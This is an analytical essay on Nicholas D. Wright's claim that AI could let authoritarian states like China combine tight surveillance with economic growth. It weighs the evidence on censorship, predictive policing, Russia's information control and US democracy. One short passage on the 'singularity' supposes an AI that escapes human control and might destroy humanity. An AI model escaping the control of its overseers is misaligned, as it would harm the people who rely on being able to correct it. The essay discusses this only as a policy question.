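# Nicholas D. Wright on artificial intelligence and domestic political regimes

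## The four chapters and their basic concepts

Nicholas D. Wright is a neuroscientist and former neurology doctor who advises the Pentagon's Joint Staff. For decades, most political observers had believed that a large industrial country could make its citizens rich in the long run only by becoming a liberal democracy. In 2018 and 2019, Wright argued that artificial intelligence (AI) might open another path, because it could let a government watch and steer its citizens closely while leaving them free enough to run a modern economy. If big states took that path, or merely believed in it, authoritarian and democratic countries would compete as models for the rest of the world, as they had in the twentieth century.

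Wright set out the argument most fully in the first four chapters of *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), a collection he edited for Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher. Specialists on China, Russia, strategy and technology wrote most of the other 23 chapters, and the last few offer artistic perspectives on the subject.

### From a magazine essay to a book

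According to the Changing Character of War Centre's profile *Dr Nicholas Wright*, Wright practised neurology in London and Oxford before researching the brain, technology and security. He first published his argument about AI in the US magazine Foreign Affairs on 10 July 2018, as *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018). That autumn he gave a talk with the same title to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Joint Staff program that asks outside scholars for advice. NSI (2018), a company that publishes the program's material, posted a summary. In December 2018 the program issued a white paper, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), edited by Wright, with two dozen other contributors. The October 2019 book has nearly the same title, the same contributors and much of the same text.

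Wright's claims became more careful between the essay and the white paper. In the essay, he writes that AI "will offer authoritarian countries a plausible alternative to liberal democracy" and that the struggle between the two systems "is set to define the twenty-first" century. In the white paper, he writes that AI "may" help to renew the competition, and he only asks how the struggle might define the century. The essay is about two rivals, digital authoritarianism and liberal democracy, and mentions Russia as a customer for Chinese equipment and an ally of China in disputes over the internet. The white paper adds a third, hybrid kind of regime, with Russia as the main example.

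Chapter 1 describes the technology as it stood in 2018 and 2019. Wright uses "AI-related technologies" to cover AI in the narrow sense, machine learning, big data and smart or connected devices. He dates their new usefulness to about 2012, when researchers roughly halved the error rate of image-recognition software on a hard test. He argues that these systems had become good at perception and at making decisions in narrow settings with plenty of data, but were still bad at judging context and needed huge sets of labelled examples to learn from. He concludes that the technology lends itself to surveillance, because it can recognise faces and speech and because governments already hold many of the records that can serve as labels.

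In chapter 2 he sorts AI's consequences for the world into three groups. He defines the main types of regime in chapter 3 and discusses China, Russia and the United States as examples. Chapter 4 is about competition between regimes: how countries export their methods and copy each other's, how a regime's domestic character affects its foreign policy, and how AI might change military crises.

Wright extended the argument to fragile democracies such as Hungary, Poland and Kenya in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, an August 2020 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation. In 2025 he published two books on war: *Warhead*, about the brain in conflict, and *Human, Machine, War*, which he edited with Michael Miklaucic and Todd Veazie.

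Regimes are a side issue in both 2025 books. In *Human, Machine, War*, Wright discusses a possible crisis between China and the United States and asks in passing whether American forces would hold off attacking China's "digital authoritarian apparatus". He also adds generating text and images to the things he says AI does well. The worry that democracies might lose is central to *Warhead*, but he now gives other grounds for it. In *The War in Your Head*, his summary of the book, he points to China's lead in manufacturing and drones and to the size of its navy. He told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that democracies must avoid losing a conventional war, fighting a nuclear war and decaying from within, the last of these being closest to the concerns of 2019.

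### Three challenges, and why Wright put regimes first

In chapter 2, Wright observes that people who debate the importance of AI often talk past one another because they have different effects in mind. He therefore separates three challenges to the global order. He defines the global order as a system that covers all of human society and has two parts: the institutions around which people's and states' expectations converge, and the distribution of power. States hold much of that power, but he also counts international bodies such as the United Nations, the financial system, and regions such as Catalonia. The definition is very broad, but it helps his argument because it means a regime can change the global order by changing what other countries think is possible, before any wealth or weapons change hands.

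Wright puts the challenge of competition between political regimes first. He gives several reasons why a country's internal system matters to other countries. Large states with distinctive regimes offer visions of the future that others may copy, as many copied the Soviet Union. Officials and the public at home influence foreign policy. Many scholars also believe that some regimes are more peaceful than others, above all because democracies have rarely if ever fought each other.

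Wright next discusses what he calls an "nth industrial revolution". He uses "nth" jokingly, because people have been announcing a fourth industrial revolution since the 1940s. AI will change how people produce things in almost every sector, and Wright discusses transport, the armed forces and health care, which made up about 18 percent of the US economy. He expected the disruption to resemble earlier ones. Drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving cars are in much the same position as shop workers who lost theirs to Amazon, and hospitals and regulators change slowly whatever the software can do. Governments would need retraining schemes and welfare systems, as they did after earlier waves of industrialisation. He still takes the disruption seriously, citing interwar Germany as an example of how badly managed social dislocation at home can upset the whole world. He adds that robots might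 take away the advantage of cheap labour, which poor countries have usually relied on to start industrialising.

The third challenge is the "singularity", the idea that accelerating progress will produce an AI that exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control. Such a system might destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident, or it might bring an age of plenty. Wright thought the singularity possible within this century. He also discusses former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's fear that people would lose their sense of themselves in a world that machines explain better than they can. Wright is less troubled by this because human self-regard survived Darwin's theory of evolution.

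Regimes came first partly because the other two challenges had received most of the attention, and Wright thought the effect on regimes equally crucial. This is a good reason to write a book about regimes, but it is not evidence that they matter more. Wright does not claim that they do, and he writes that failure on any of the three would be catastrophic.

Wright, who had worked in the nuclear policy program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the singularity with nuclear weapons, which also gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Avoiding nuclear war took careful management and luck. Stopping the weapons from spreading was hard, and despite considerable success the world failed to keep them from North Korea. Wright doubts that anyone could persuade Russian, Chinese or American leaders to halt AI programs that they consider vital to their security, so he expects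 that states will have to manage the singularity as best they can, with "grossly imperfect" results. Because nobody knows when, how or whether it will happen, he thinks planning for it is of limited use and that other problems need attention "and a lot sooner".

The nuclear comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone fires it, which has given governments decades to notice their mistakes and add safeguards. An AI that had escaped human control, which is what Wright means by the singularity, might allow no time to learn. In that case, an uncertain date is a reason to start early. In a May 2020 review of the book, which the Nepalese news site Khabarhub reposted from an Air Force journal, a professor of security studies leaned this way, calling the singularity passage "a serious and a major claim". The reviewer noted that the Chinese, Russian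 and American models all rest on the assumption that governments will be able to control AI. Wright's ranking depends on the same assumption, at least for the period he had in view.

As of late 2026, some forecasters expect that period to be shorter. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in "Q3.5 Timelines Update", gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would leave little time for the problems Wright thought more pressing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, Wright's order of priorities still makes sense.

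### Types of regime and the meaning of "digital"

Wright defines a domestic political regime as a system of social organisation that includes the government, the institutions of the state and the ways both interact with the rest of society. The last part matters most for his purposes, because it means that a change in how a state deals with technology companies, or in how officials collect information about citizens, changes the regime itself, even when the constitution stays the same.

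Wright takes his main definitions from a politics textbook by Andrew Heywood. A liberal democratic regime combines regular, competitive elections under universal suffrage with checks that protect citizens from the state. An authoritarian regime exercises authority from above, regardless of popular consent. Unlike a totalitarian regime, it does not try to abolish the line between the state and civil society, so it may tolerate considerable economic or religious freedom. This tolerance is important to Wright's whole argument because a government that wants a rich country has to leave people some room to trade, invent and exchange information. A hybrid regime combines democratic and authoritarian features. Wright stresses that such regimes are often stable and not necessarily in transition to another type.

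Under these definitions, Singapore is a hybrid regime. It holds regular elections under universal suffrage, and opposition parties win seats, so its government does not simply rule regardless of consent. But the People's Action Party has governed continuously since 1959, and the law restricts protest and the press more tightly than a liberal democracy would. The hybrid label is not very informative, because it also applies to Russia. Political scientists have proposed many finer categories, and Wright reproduces a diagram of them before he merges them all "for simplicity".

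Singapore is also a problem for the larger argument, because it is among the richest countries per head and became rich under firm political control long before AI was of any use to a government. In a note, Wright sets it aside as "a tiny city state with an extraordinary first leader in Lee Kuan Yew". Size seems a fair reason to do so. A port city can live off the trade of a whole region and has no poor countryside to develop, so its methods might well fail in a country of a billion people. The point about Lee is weaker, since he stepped down as prime minister in 1990 and the system has outlived him. Singapore therefore does not refute Wright's claim about large countries, but it does suggest that a state can combine wealth and control without AI.

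Wright argues that each of the three types was acquiring a digital variant: digital authoritarianism in China, a digital hybrid regime in Russia and digital liberal democracy in the United States. He calls a regime digital when how it functions depends critically on the actions that digital technologies make possible. These technologies include computers, the internet and large databases as well as AI, so a regime can be digital without using much AI.

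The strictness of the definition depends on the word "critically". China's internet filtering system, the Great Firewall, plainly meets it, because without the internet there would be nothing to filter. Wright's American example is the election of Donald Trump and his use of social media as president. Social media changed how American politicians reach voters, but Congress, the courts and elections would continue without it, so this example fits only a loose reading of the definition. Wright expected the largest departure from earlier practice in authoritarian regimes, where the new technology could strengthen surveillance, filtering and prediction. He acknowledged that AI mattered in 2019 more for what it promised than for what it was already doing at scale. Governments were building databases because they expected to be able to analyse them later.

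### Waves of democratization

Wright uses a historical pattern to support the idea of a new, digital form of authoritarianism. The pattern comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who in 1991 described democracy as spreading in waves, each followed by a "reverse wave" in which authoritarian rule expanded. The first wave began in the 1820s and produced some 29 democracies. A reverse wave started in 1922, when Mussolini came to power in Italy, and by 1942 only 12 were left. A second wave after the Second World War raised the number to 36 in 1962, and another reverse wave reduced it to 30 by 1975. The third wave began in 1974, and at least 30 countries became democratic between then and 1990. Wright says this wave ended around 2006 and a third reverse wave followed.

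Wright points out that each earlier reverse wave came with a new form of authoritarian rule. Fascism emerged in the interwar years, with a mass following, an ideology and a party that tried to reach into most of society. Bureaucratic authoritarianism followed in the 1960s, when Latin American armed forces governed as institutions, with their own economic policies and no plan to hand back power. Digital authoritarianism would be the present wave's new form. Wright finds it remarkable that Huntington suggested in 1991 that a third reverse wave might involve an "electronic dictatorship".

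Two cases are a thin basis for a prediction, and these two are not much alike. The interwar reverse wave removed 17 of 29 democracies. The later one removed six of 36, and Wright describes its new form of authoritarianism by contrast with earlier military rule in a single region. Neither fascism nor bureaucratic authoritarianism owed its character to a new technology, so the pattern gives no particular reason to expect that the next form will. Communism does not fit the pattern. Wright counts it among the great rivals of liberal democracy, yet the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, when the number of democracies was still rising by Huntington's dates. A new form of authoritarianism can therefore arise without a reverse wave. The timing is also a problem. By Wright's own account, the present reverse wave began about six years before the technical advances of 2012, so AI cannot explain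 why democracy stopped spreading, though it might strengthen authoritarian rule now.

In 2019 it was uncertain whether democracy had begun to retreat. Wright relies on Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, for the claim that democracy had declined for a decade. In a note he also cites the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who argued in 2015 that the number of democracies had held steady.

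Later figures favour Wright on this point. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* found that global freedom fell in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, with rights deteriorating in 60 countries and improving in 34. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. V-Dem's totals are not directly comparable with Huntington's, because V-Dem applies its own criteria and the world now has many more states than in 1942 or 1962.

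V-Dem's breakdown gives less support to the idea that digital authoritarianism is the typical form of the present reverse wave. Of the 91 autocracies, 56 hold multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards, and only 35, including China, are closed. Most countries in the larger group would count as hybrid regimes in Wright's terms. If the wave has a form of its own, Russia's kind of regime is a better candidate than China's, judging by the number of countries.

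## Digital authoritarianism and the Chinese case

China's kind of regime may be less common than Russia's, but Wright gives it the most attention because he thinks AI changes authoritarian rule more than any other kind. His reasoning is spread over chapters 1 and 3. It comes down to five premises:

1. The advances in AI since 2012 are mainly in perception, such as recognising faces and speech, and perception is what surveillance needs.
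2. AI lets a government censor selectively, so people can still exchange the information that business and science depend on.
3. A state can join broad data, meaning the mass of data that people generate through phones, platforms and sensors, to ground truth data, meaning reliable records such as tax, medical and criminal files. It can then predict cheaply who is likely to dissent.
4. People who know that the state is watching censor themselves, and acting like a loyal citizen gradually changes what they believe.
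5. AI improves central planning, so the state can steer an economy better than Soviet planners could.

Wright concludes that a large country might plausibly grow rich while its government keeps tight control. He grants that people in democracies may doubt whether this model can work in the long run, but he thinks China's leaders could reasonably aim for it.

Wright gives two more reasons why authoritarian rulers might try digital authoritarianism. First, AI gives them a persuasive argument that they can now compete with liberal democracies at making citizens rich, after their predecessors repeatedly failed. This argument can guide policy long before anyone knows whether it is true. Wright points out that fascism and communism lost only after governments had tried them thoroughly and failed. Second, digital control provides insurance against disappointing growth. If China's economy stalls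 at a middling income, its government will by then have perhaps the most formidable system for controlling dissent that anyone has built.

The insurance claim makes the rest of the argument harder to test. If a government gains from surveillance whether or not the economy grows, China's heavy spending on surveillance is not evidence that its leaders expect to combine control with wealth.

### Perception, context and human censors

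Wright illustrates the technical advance with two papers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Such a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the network's answers match the labels. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a program to play many Atari video games from little more than the screen pixels and the score. Wright attributes the advance to faster computers, bigger datasets and several moderate improvements in the algorithms.

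The program trained on photographs had the right answer for each one, and the program trained on games could play them over and over, so both had plenty of feedback. The software of 2018 and 2019 depended on labeled data and might fail to recognize whether a baby in a picture was holding a toothbrush or a gun. Wright therefore expected surveillance to stay "semi-automated for the foreseeable future", with many people employed to label data and supply context.

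Language models have eased both limits. They can take account of a whole conversation and sort text by following a written instruction instead of learning from thousands of labelled examples. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded speech and shifts in what is politically sensitive, and to read posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. The Hong Kong activist Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, likewise describes software doing the first scan and people deciding the ambiguous cases.

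Police forces have started to use language models too. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that pools data from across the city. Ryan and colleagues judge that such platforms are still at an early stage in using generative AI. Prosecutors have gone further in Shanghai, where a system built on language models recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and file an approval form. As Wright expected, people remain in the system, but the software also acts as a check on their decisions.

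Wright's forecast has therefore held so far, though the reason has partly changed. Human censors are now useful mainly because they know what the party currently objects to, and less because software cannot read a post. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances to reduce this need for human censors as well.

### Predicting dissent

Wright's most ambitious claim is that AI can help a state identify likely offenders before they have done anything. The state gathers broad data on everyone, such as where their phones go, what they buy and whom they contact. For some people it also holds ground truth data, for example a conviction or a record of tax evasion. A program learns which patterns in the broad data tend to accompany which records. It then scores everyone else, and the police focus on people with high scores. Wright likens this to medical software that finds signs of disease in people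 who still feel well.

Wright illustrates the method with Smart Finance, a Chinese lender that judged people's creditworthiness from details such as how fast they typed and how much charge their phone batteries held. Nobody has to know why battery charge matters, as long as it helps predict who repays. Press reports described the results as highly accurate. Wright thinks China's advantage comes from its freedom to combine the two kinds of data, a practice democracies restrict, rather than from its number of users, since American platforms have more worldwide.

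However, a lender has an easier task than a police force, because it eventually finds out whether each borrower repaid and can correct its program. Police who detain a man before he acts never learn whether he would have acted. Active dissidents are also rare, so even an accurate test for them is unreliable.

The following numbers are illustrative and come from neither Wright nor any Chinese system. Suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people contains 1,000 dissidents, and that a test flags 99 percent of dissidents (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). The test flags 990 dissidents and 9,990 other people, who are 1 percent of the remaining 999,000. Dissidents therefore make up 990 of the 10,980 people flagged, or about 9 percent.

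The test lets the police ignore about 99 percent of the city while missing only ten dissidents. But they must then investigate 10,980 people to find the other 990. If they skip the investigation and punish everyone flagged, they punish about ten innocent people for every dissident. A second test of the same quality would raise the share of dissidents among people flagged by both to about 91 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two programs trained on the same phone and police records would probably make many of the same mistakes.

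Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, base their case against predictive control on this problem. If a government lowers the threshold for calling someone risky, it catches more opponents but also more innocent people; if it raises the threshold, it misses real threats. They go too far in saying that better AI cannot remove the difficulty. In the example above, a specificity of 99.99 percent would cut the number of innocent people flagged to about 100. They argue more persuasively that such specificity is hard to reach when people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

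The political scientist Jennifer Pan offers a different reply. In an interview with the China scholar Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she said that Chinese officials have reason to tolerate many false alarms if that helps them avoid missing a real threat. The example of Xinjiang, the western region where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, supports her point. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the software that police used there wrongly classed some people as high risk, and the police had orders to follow it without question. The government accepted these errors even though they harmed innocent people.

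It can do so only while the people affected are few or powerless. Pan thinks protests broke out across China in late 2022 because the covid lockdowns had begun to spoil daily life for much of the population. Whether control is cheap therefore depends on how many people the errors affect as well as on the price of the software.

### Fear and the quality of data

Wright also argues that a state does not need to investigate everyone if people censor themselves for fear that it might. He calls self-censorship perhaps the most important tool of the Stasi, the East German secret police. AI would strengthen it, because people would fear that even ordinary habits, such as how long they look at part of a phone screen, could reveal their thoughts. He claims that "behavior builds belief". Attitudes to seat belts changed when governments made people wear them, and he suggests that people who have to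 act as responsible citizens all day may change in a similar way.

The comparison with seat belts is weak. Drivers who get used to a seat belt have little reason to go on disliking it, but people who praise the party because a camera may be watching know why they are doing it and need not come to believe the praise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "preference falsification", a term borrowed from the economist Timur Kuran. Citizens pretend to be loyal while keeping their grievances, and rulers may mistake the pretence for support.

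Self-censorship also spoils the data that AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tests it on censorship software. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content.

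Yang found that the software became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises, when people say things they had kept out of the posts used to train it. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control. Law doubts that foreign posts can fully solve the problem, since people in China use puns and code words that differ from the language of Chinese speakers abroad.

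If Yang is right, two of Wright's premises work against each other. Fear makes people hide their opinions, so the state has less evidence for predicting who will dissent. A government might be content that people stay quiet, but it would be more likely to miss their anger.

One can reply that posts are the easiest kind of data to fake. Tax files, payment histories and phone movements, all of which Wright has in mind, are much harder to disguise. Chinese police did trace people after the 2022 protests. Ryan and colleagues report that officers visited the homes of some people who had covered their faces and had no contact with police at the time. Moreover, Yang's experiment concerned text censorship, not predicting what particular people will do.

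The reply is sound about broad data but weaker on ground truth. Tax files are good labels for a program that looks for tax evaders, but there is no equally good record of who opposes the government. Criminal files show whom the police arrested, so a program trained on them learns the habits of the police, including their suspicion of Uyghurs. Location data can show who attended a protest, but identifying people after the event is much easier than prediction.

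### Censorship, innovation and planning

Wright's conclusion could still hold if imperfect control left the economy free to grow. He cites China's internet filters as an early case of selective censorship, and Chinese AI companies have since shown that good technology can be built under censorship. Pan and her fellow China scholar Molly Roberts told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on tasks unrelated to politics.

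Censorship of political topics can also remove non-political information. Pan was using DeepSeek to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and the app deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information she wanted. Nobody knows how often this happens.

Censorship also shapes what the models learn. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on each encyclopedia and found that the two versions linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. Such a bias may matter a great deal to anyone studying Chinese society, even if it matters little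 to an engineer.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, provides the best evidence that control and innovation can reinforce each other. The economists matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the software that AI firms had registered. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Because places with unrest might differ in other ways, the economists repeated the analysis using only unrest that they could predict from local weather, and the result held.

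They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which partly supports the idea that AI makes control cheaper.

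The firms also benefited. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers. Other AI firms did not seem to lose out.

These results support Wright's argument about perception and show that repression need not stifle innovation in the industry that serves it. They do not establish that repression makes a country rich, because facial recognition is one small industry with unusually strong demand from one customer, and a count of new products is a poor measure of their value. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that its AI innovation does not come mainly from repression. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the same exchange of data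 and technology between state and industry, but also considers how censorship and surveillance might hinder research.

Economists have another explanation for why authoritarian countries fall behind, which Wright's premises do not address. A ruler unrestrained by courts may seize what investors and inventors have built, so people invest and invent less. Beraja and colleagues mention Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, as a successful entrepreneur who suffered for angering the party. Wright also cites Ma, but for the idea that planners with enough data could predict market forces and direct an economy well. Surveillance does not protect business owners from the government, and it may make them easier to threaten.

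The idea about planning also has problems. Farrell argues that officials distort any figures on which their careers depend, and that software trained on false figures repeats the falsehoods. Sensors and payment records avoid some of this distortion because officials don't fill them in, but the agencies that hold such data may refuse to share them. In the same book as Wright's chapters, Jeffrey Ding of the University of Oxford describes rival departments keeping their data on separate "data islands". He also notes that by 2018 the government had invested only $12 billion of the $150 billion it had announced for semiconductors. Wright's conclusion could still hold without better planning, since China already relies heavily on markets, but he would have one less reason to expect wealth.

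### China's capability and intentions

Wright was confident in 2018 that China could build a digital authoritarian regime. China had spent at least $196 billion on internal security the year before. It had already built the Great Firewall, a vast computing project, and smartphones were about as common there as in Western Europe. In Xinjiang it was building the most complete surveillance state anywhere, which it could later extend to the rest of the country. Detailed records on Xinjiang's closely watched population could also be used to train software for use elsewhere.

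Xinjiang is a poor model of cheap control, though, because the state relied on mass detention there as well as data. It is also unclear whether AI has reduced China's overall spending on internal security. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that this spending reached $198.5 billion in 2019, more than China's official military budget. That figure and Wright's come from different sources, so they do not show a trend, but neither suggests that control had become cheap.

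Wright is more guarded about China's intentions. He accepts that many of its systems may continue old authoritarian practices, and that nobody is likely to find a complete blueprint. His main evidence is the government's 2017 plan for AI, which gives the technology "an irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. He also argues that intentions may not matter much, because a government that comes to depend on such systems has built a digital authoritarian regime whether it meant to or not.

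Two other contributors to the book complicate Wright's account. Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the social credit system, which Wright describes as a plan to measure every citizen's good conduct. She found a mixture of blacklists, rewards and local experiments, with no single national score and little or no use of AI. The city of Suzhou gave residents between 100 and 200 "Osmanthus Points", with extra points for donating blood or volunteering. In Fuzhou, someone with a good score could borrow an umbrella without a deposit. Officials complained of poor data and of departments that would not share it, and 81 percent of mayors surveyed at a conference thought that full success would take about another ten years. Wright's account of prediction depends on joining data from different sources, which Chinese cities were finding very hard in 2018.

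They have made progress since. Shanghai's "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek, links police, prosecutors and courts. Ryan and colleagues cite two academics who found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to advise on matters such as arrest and bail. This is close to the joined data Wright described, but the system assesses people the police already suspect rather than searching a whole population for future dissidents.

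Samantha Hoffman, then a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, traces the ambition to long before modern AI. The Chinese Communist Party has spoken of "social management" since 1949, and by the late 1970s its theorists wanted to automate it with ideas from systems engineering. In 2001 and 2002, Shanghai began dividing neighbourhoods into grids, each with a manager to collect information. Hoffman's history strengthens Wright's case on intention by showing that party leaders have wanted something like this for decades, but it weakens his suggestion that AI has produced a new form of authoritarian rule. Hoffman also warns that officials who run the surveillance can turn it against rivals inside the party, a danger that better data will not remove.

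It is still unclear whether such a regime can make a large country rich. For the year from July 2026, the World Bank classifies countries as high-income if their 2025 income per head was above $14,375, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026*, a briefing from an Indian exam-coaching service. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* lists China as still in the upper-middle-income group, just below. Even if China crosses that threshold, its people will have a fraction of the average American income, and most of the country's income growth will have been achieved with markets, exports and older methods of control.

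## Digital hybrid regimes and digital democracies

China, Russia and the United States use much the same devices. A phone that recognises its owner's face works the same way in Shanghai, Moscow and Chicago. In chapter 3, Wright therefore looks for the difference between digital regimes in what each state does with the technology, and he names five factors:

- Laws differ in how much privacy they protect in normal times and in how far they permit mass surveillance.
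- Every state's security services watch some people at home. Regimes differ in how much of the population the services watch, whether ordinary police take part, and whether leaders use the results against political opponents.
- Companies hold much of the broad data, while governments hold or regulate most ground truth data. Some regimes let officials and firms join the two far more freely than others do.
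- Governments control information negatively, by censoring it, and positively, by spreading propaganda. All of them probably block something, such as child pornography, but the amount and the methods vary.
- Large databases and interception equipment take years to build, so a regime's infrastructure limits what it can do next.

A government can change any of these without amending its constitution or cancelling an election, so the list is more useful than the three regime labels for noticing when a democracy starts to resemble its rivals in one respect but not others.

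### How Russia manages information

Wright describes Russia only briefly, as a country that holds contested elections but restricts who can take part. Its government relies less than China's on technical censorship and more on steering what people read and believe. It also watches online activity through SORM, a system of monitoring equipment at key points in the Russian internet. Because Russia has no technology companies on the scale of Alibaba or Tencent, Wright expected its use of AI for surveillance to stay far more limited than China's, unless it could get systems from abroad.

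Jaclyn Kerr of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains the methods in chapter 8 of the same book. Through the 2000s the Russian internet was almost uncensored, even as the government tightened its control of the mainstream media. That changed after the mass protests of 2011 and 2012, organised partly through social media. From 2012 the government kept a blacklist of banned websites, and it soon added laws against piracy and "extremism". A 2014 law required any blogger with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow the rules for news media. Officials rarely enforced such laws systematically. They punished a few sites as a warning, and other publishers became more careful.

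They also pressured owners. Pavel Durov, who founded Russia's most popular social network, VKontakte, lost his post as chief executive in 2014 and had to sell his shares, which left businessmen close to the Kremlin with a majority stake. Durov said he had refused to hand over users' information or block pages about opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption campaign.

The manipulation can work without persuading everyone of an official story. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, government agents spread many rival explanations, which left readers confused about what had happened. In other cases, agents interrupted critical conversations, filled political hashtags with light entertainment, or sent different messages to different groups to deepen their quarrels. Hackers could overload an opposition website with traffic at a sensitive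 moment, making it seem to have a technical fault. Youth groups, paid video producers and friendly bloggers did much of this work, which let officials deny any part in it. People could still publish and find criticism of the government, but it was less likely to grow into organised protest.

SORM supports these methods by letting the security services see who is talking to whom. An August 2014 decree extended it from internet providers to social media platforms. Amendments passed in 2016 required companies to keep the content of messages for six months, and required telecoms and internet providers to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for three years. Kerr thinks these archives probably gave Russia much material for experiments with AI. This qualifies Wright's point about technology giants, because a state that can order every company to store its users' messages can obtain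 broad data without a company like Tencent, though it still needs engineers who can make the data useful.

Kerr warned against seeing too much design in Russia's approach. Its light censorship came partly from experiment and partly from failure to build anything stronger. When the regulator ordered a block on Durov's next venture, the messaging app Telegram, in April 2018, the attempt disrupted many unrelated sites, but Telegram stayed accessible. Kerr left open whether Russia would eventually converge with China, but thought it more likely that, if the existing approach kept working, Russia would use AI for better-targeted and more believable propaganda.

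### Russia since 2022

Russia has since moved closer to China's methods. Within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and parliament set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false" information about the armed forces. In 2025 the regulator restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. Authorities in many regions repeatedly shut off mobile internet that year, citing Ukrainian drone attacks. These shutdowns are the opposite of the selective control that Wright expected AI to make possible, because they stop everything that uses mobile internet, including card payments and taxi apps.

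The label "hybrid" has also become harder to defend for Russia. The V-Dem Institute still classes the country as an electoral autocracy, not a closed one like China. Freedom House rates it "Not Free", as it did when Wright was writing. Vladimir Putin officially won 87 percent of the vote in the March 2024 presidential election. The authorities had kept Boris Nadezhdin, the one openly anti-war candidate, off the ballot, and Navalny had died in prison a month earlier.

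Russia therefore remains hybrid only in that it still holds elections with more than one candidate. Wright noted that the regime had taken on more features of a one-party dictatorship under Putin. But he also stressed that hybrid regimes are often stable, and Russia, his main example, has not been a stable one. Kerr's account of the methods may now fit other hybrid regimes, with weaker censorship and more active oppositions, better than it fits Russia.

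### Wright's guarded optimism about the United States

Wright finds grounds for "guarded optimism" about established democracies. He relies first on path dependence, the tendency of countries to continue in the direction in which they started. A country with strong traditions of individual liberty will probably use AI differently from one without them, and Americans have pushed back against mass surveillance before. One of his examples is Total Information Awareness, a program in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to search many databases at once for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped funding it in 2003. Another is the domestic surveillance that the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Wright admits that the resistance has had "variable success". In the Snowden case, the government had collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before the public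 knew enough to object.

Wright also expects democracies to restrain the technology companies, as they restrained earlier monopolies. He mentions Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts and the limits the US government placed on Microsoft as the internet grew. These examples suggest that restraint is possible but can be slow. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, but the Supreme Court did not break up Standard Oil until 1911, and Microsoft was never broken up.

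He makes a similar argument about the media. Societies eventually regulated earlier technologies, and he thinks rules on who counts as a publisher will catch up with social media. His evidence is that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg resisted labelling political advertisements until he was "forced to change" in 2017. However, Zuckerberg gave way to public and political pressure, not to a new federal law, so the episode is better evidence that companies fear regulation than that the rules will catch up.

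Wright also saw little appetite in established democracies for a different system. He contrasted them with Brazil, where 48 percent of people polled in late 2016 wanted a strong leader who would ignore the rules. By March 2018 the figure was 89 percent.

Wright's most unusual argument is that a digital authoritarian rival might make democracies more careful with data. Few people care about the details of data policy, and the harm from joining tax files to phone records seems remote. Once China has built a surveillance state by combining such records, people can easily picture the harm, and governments and companies have to explain how their own practices differ from China's.

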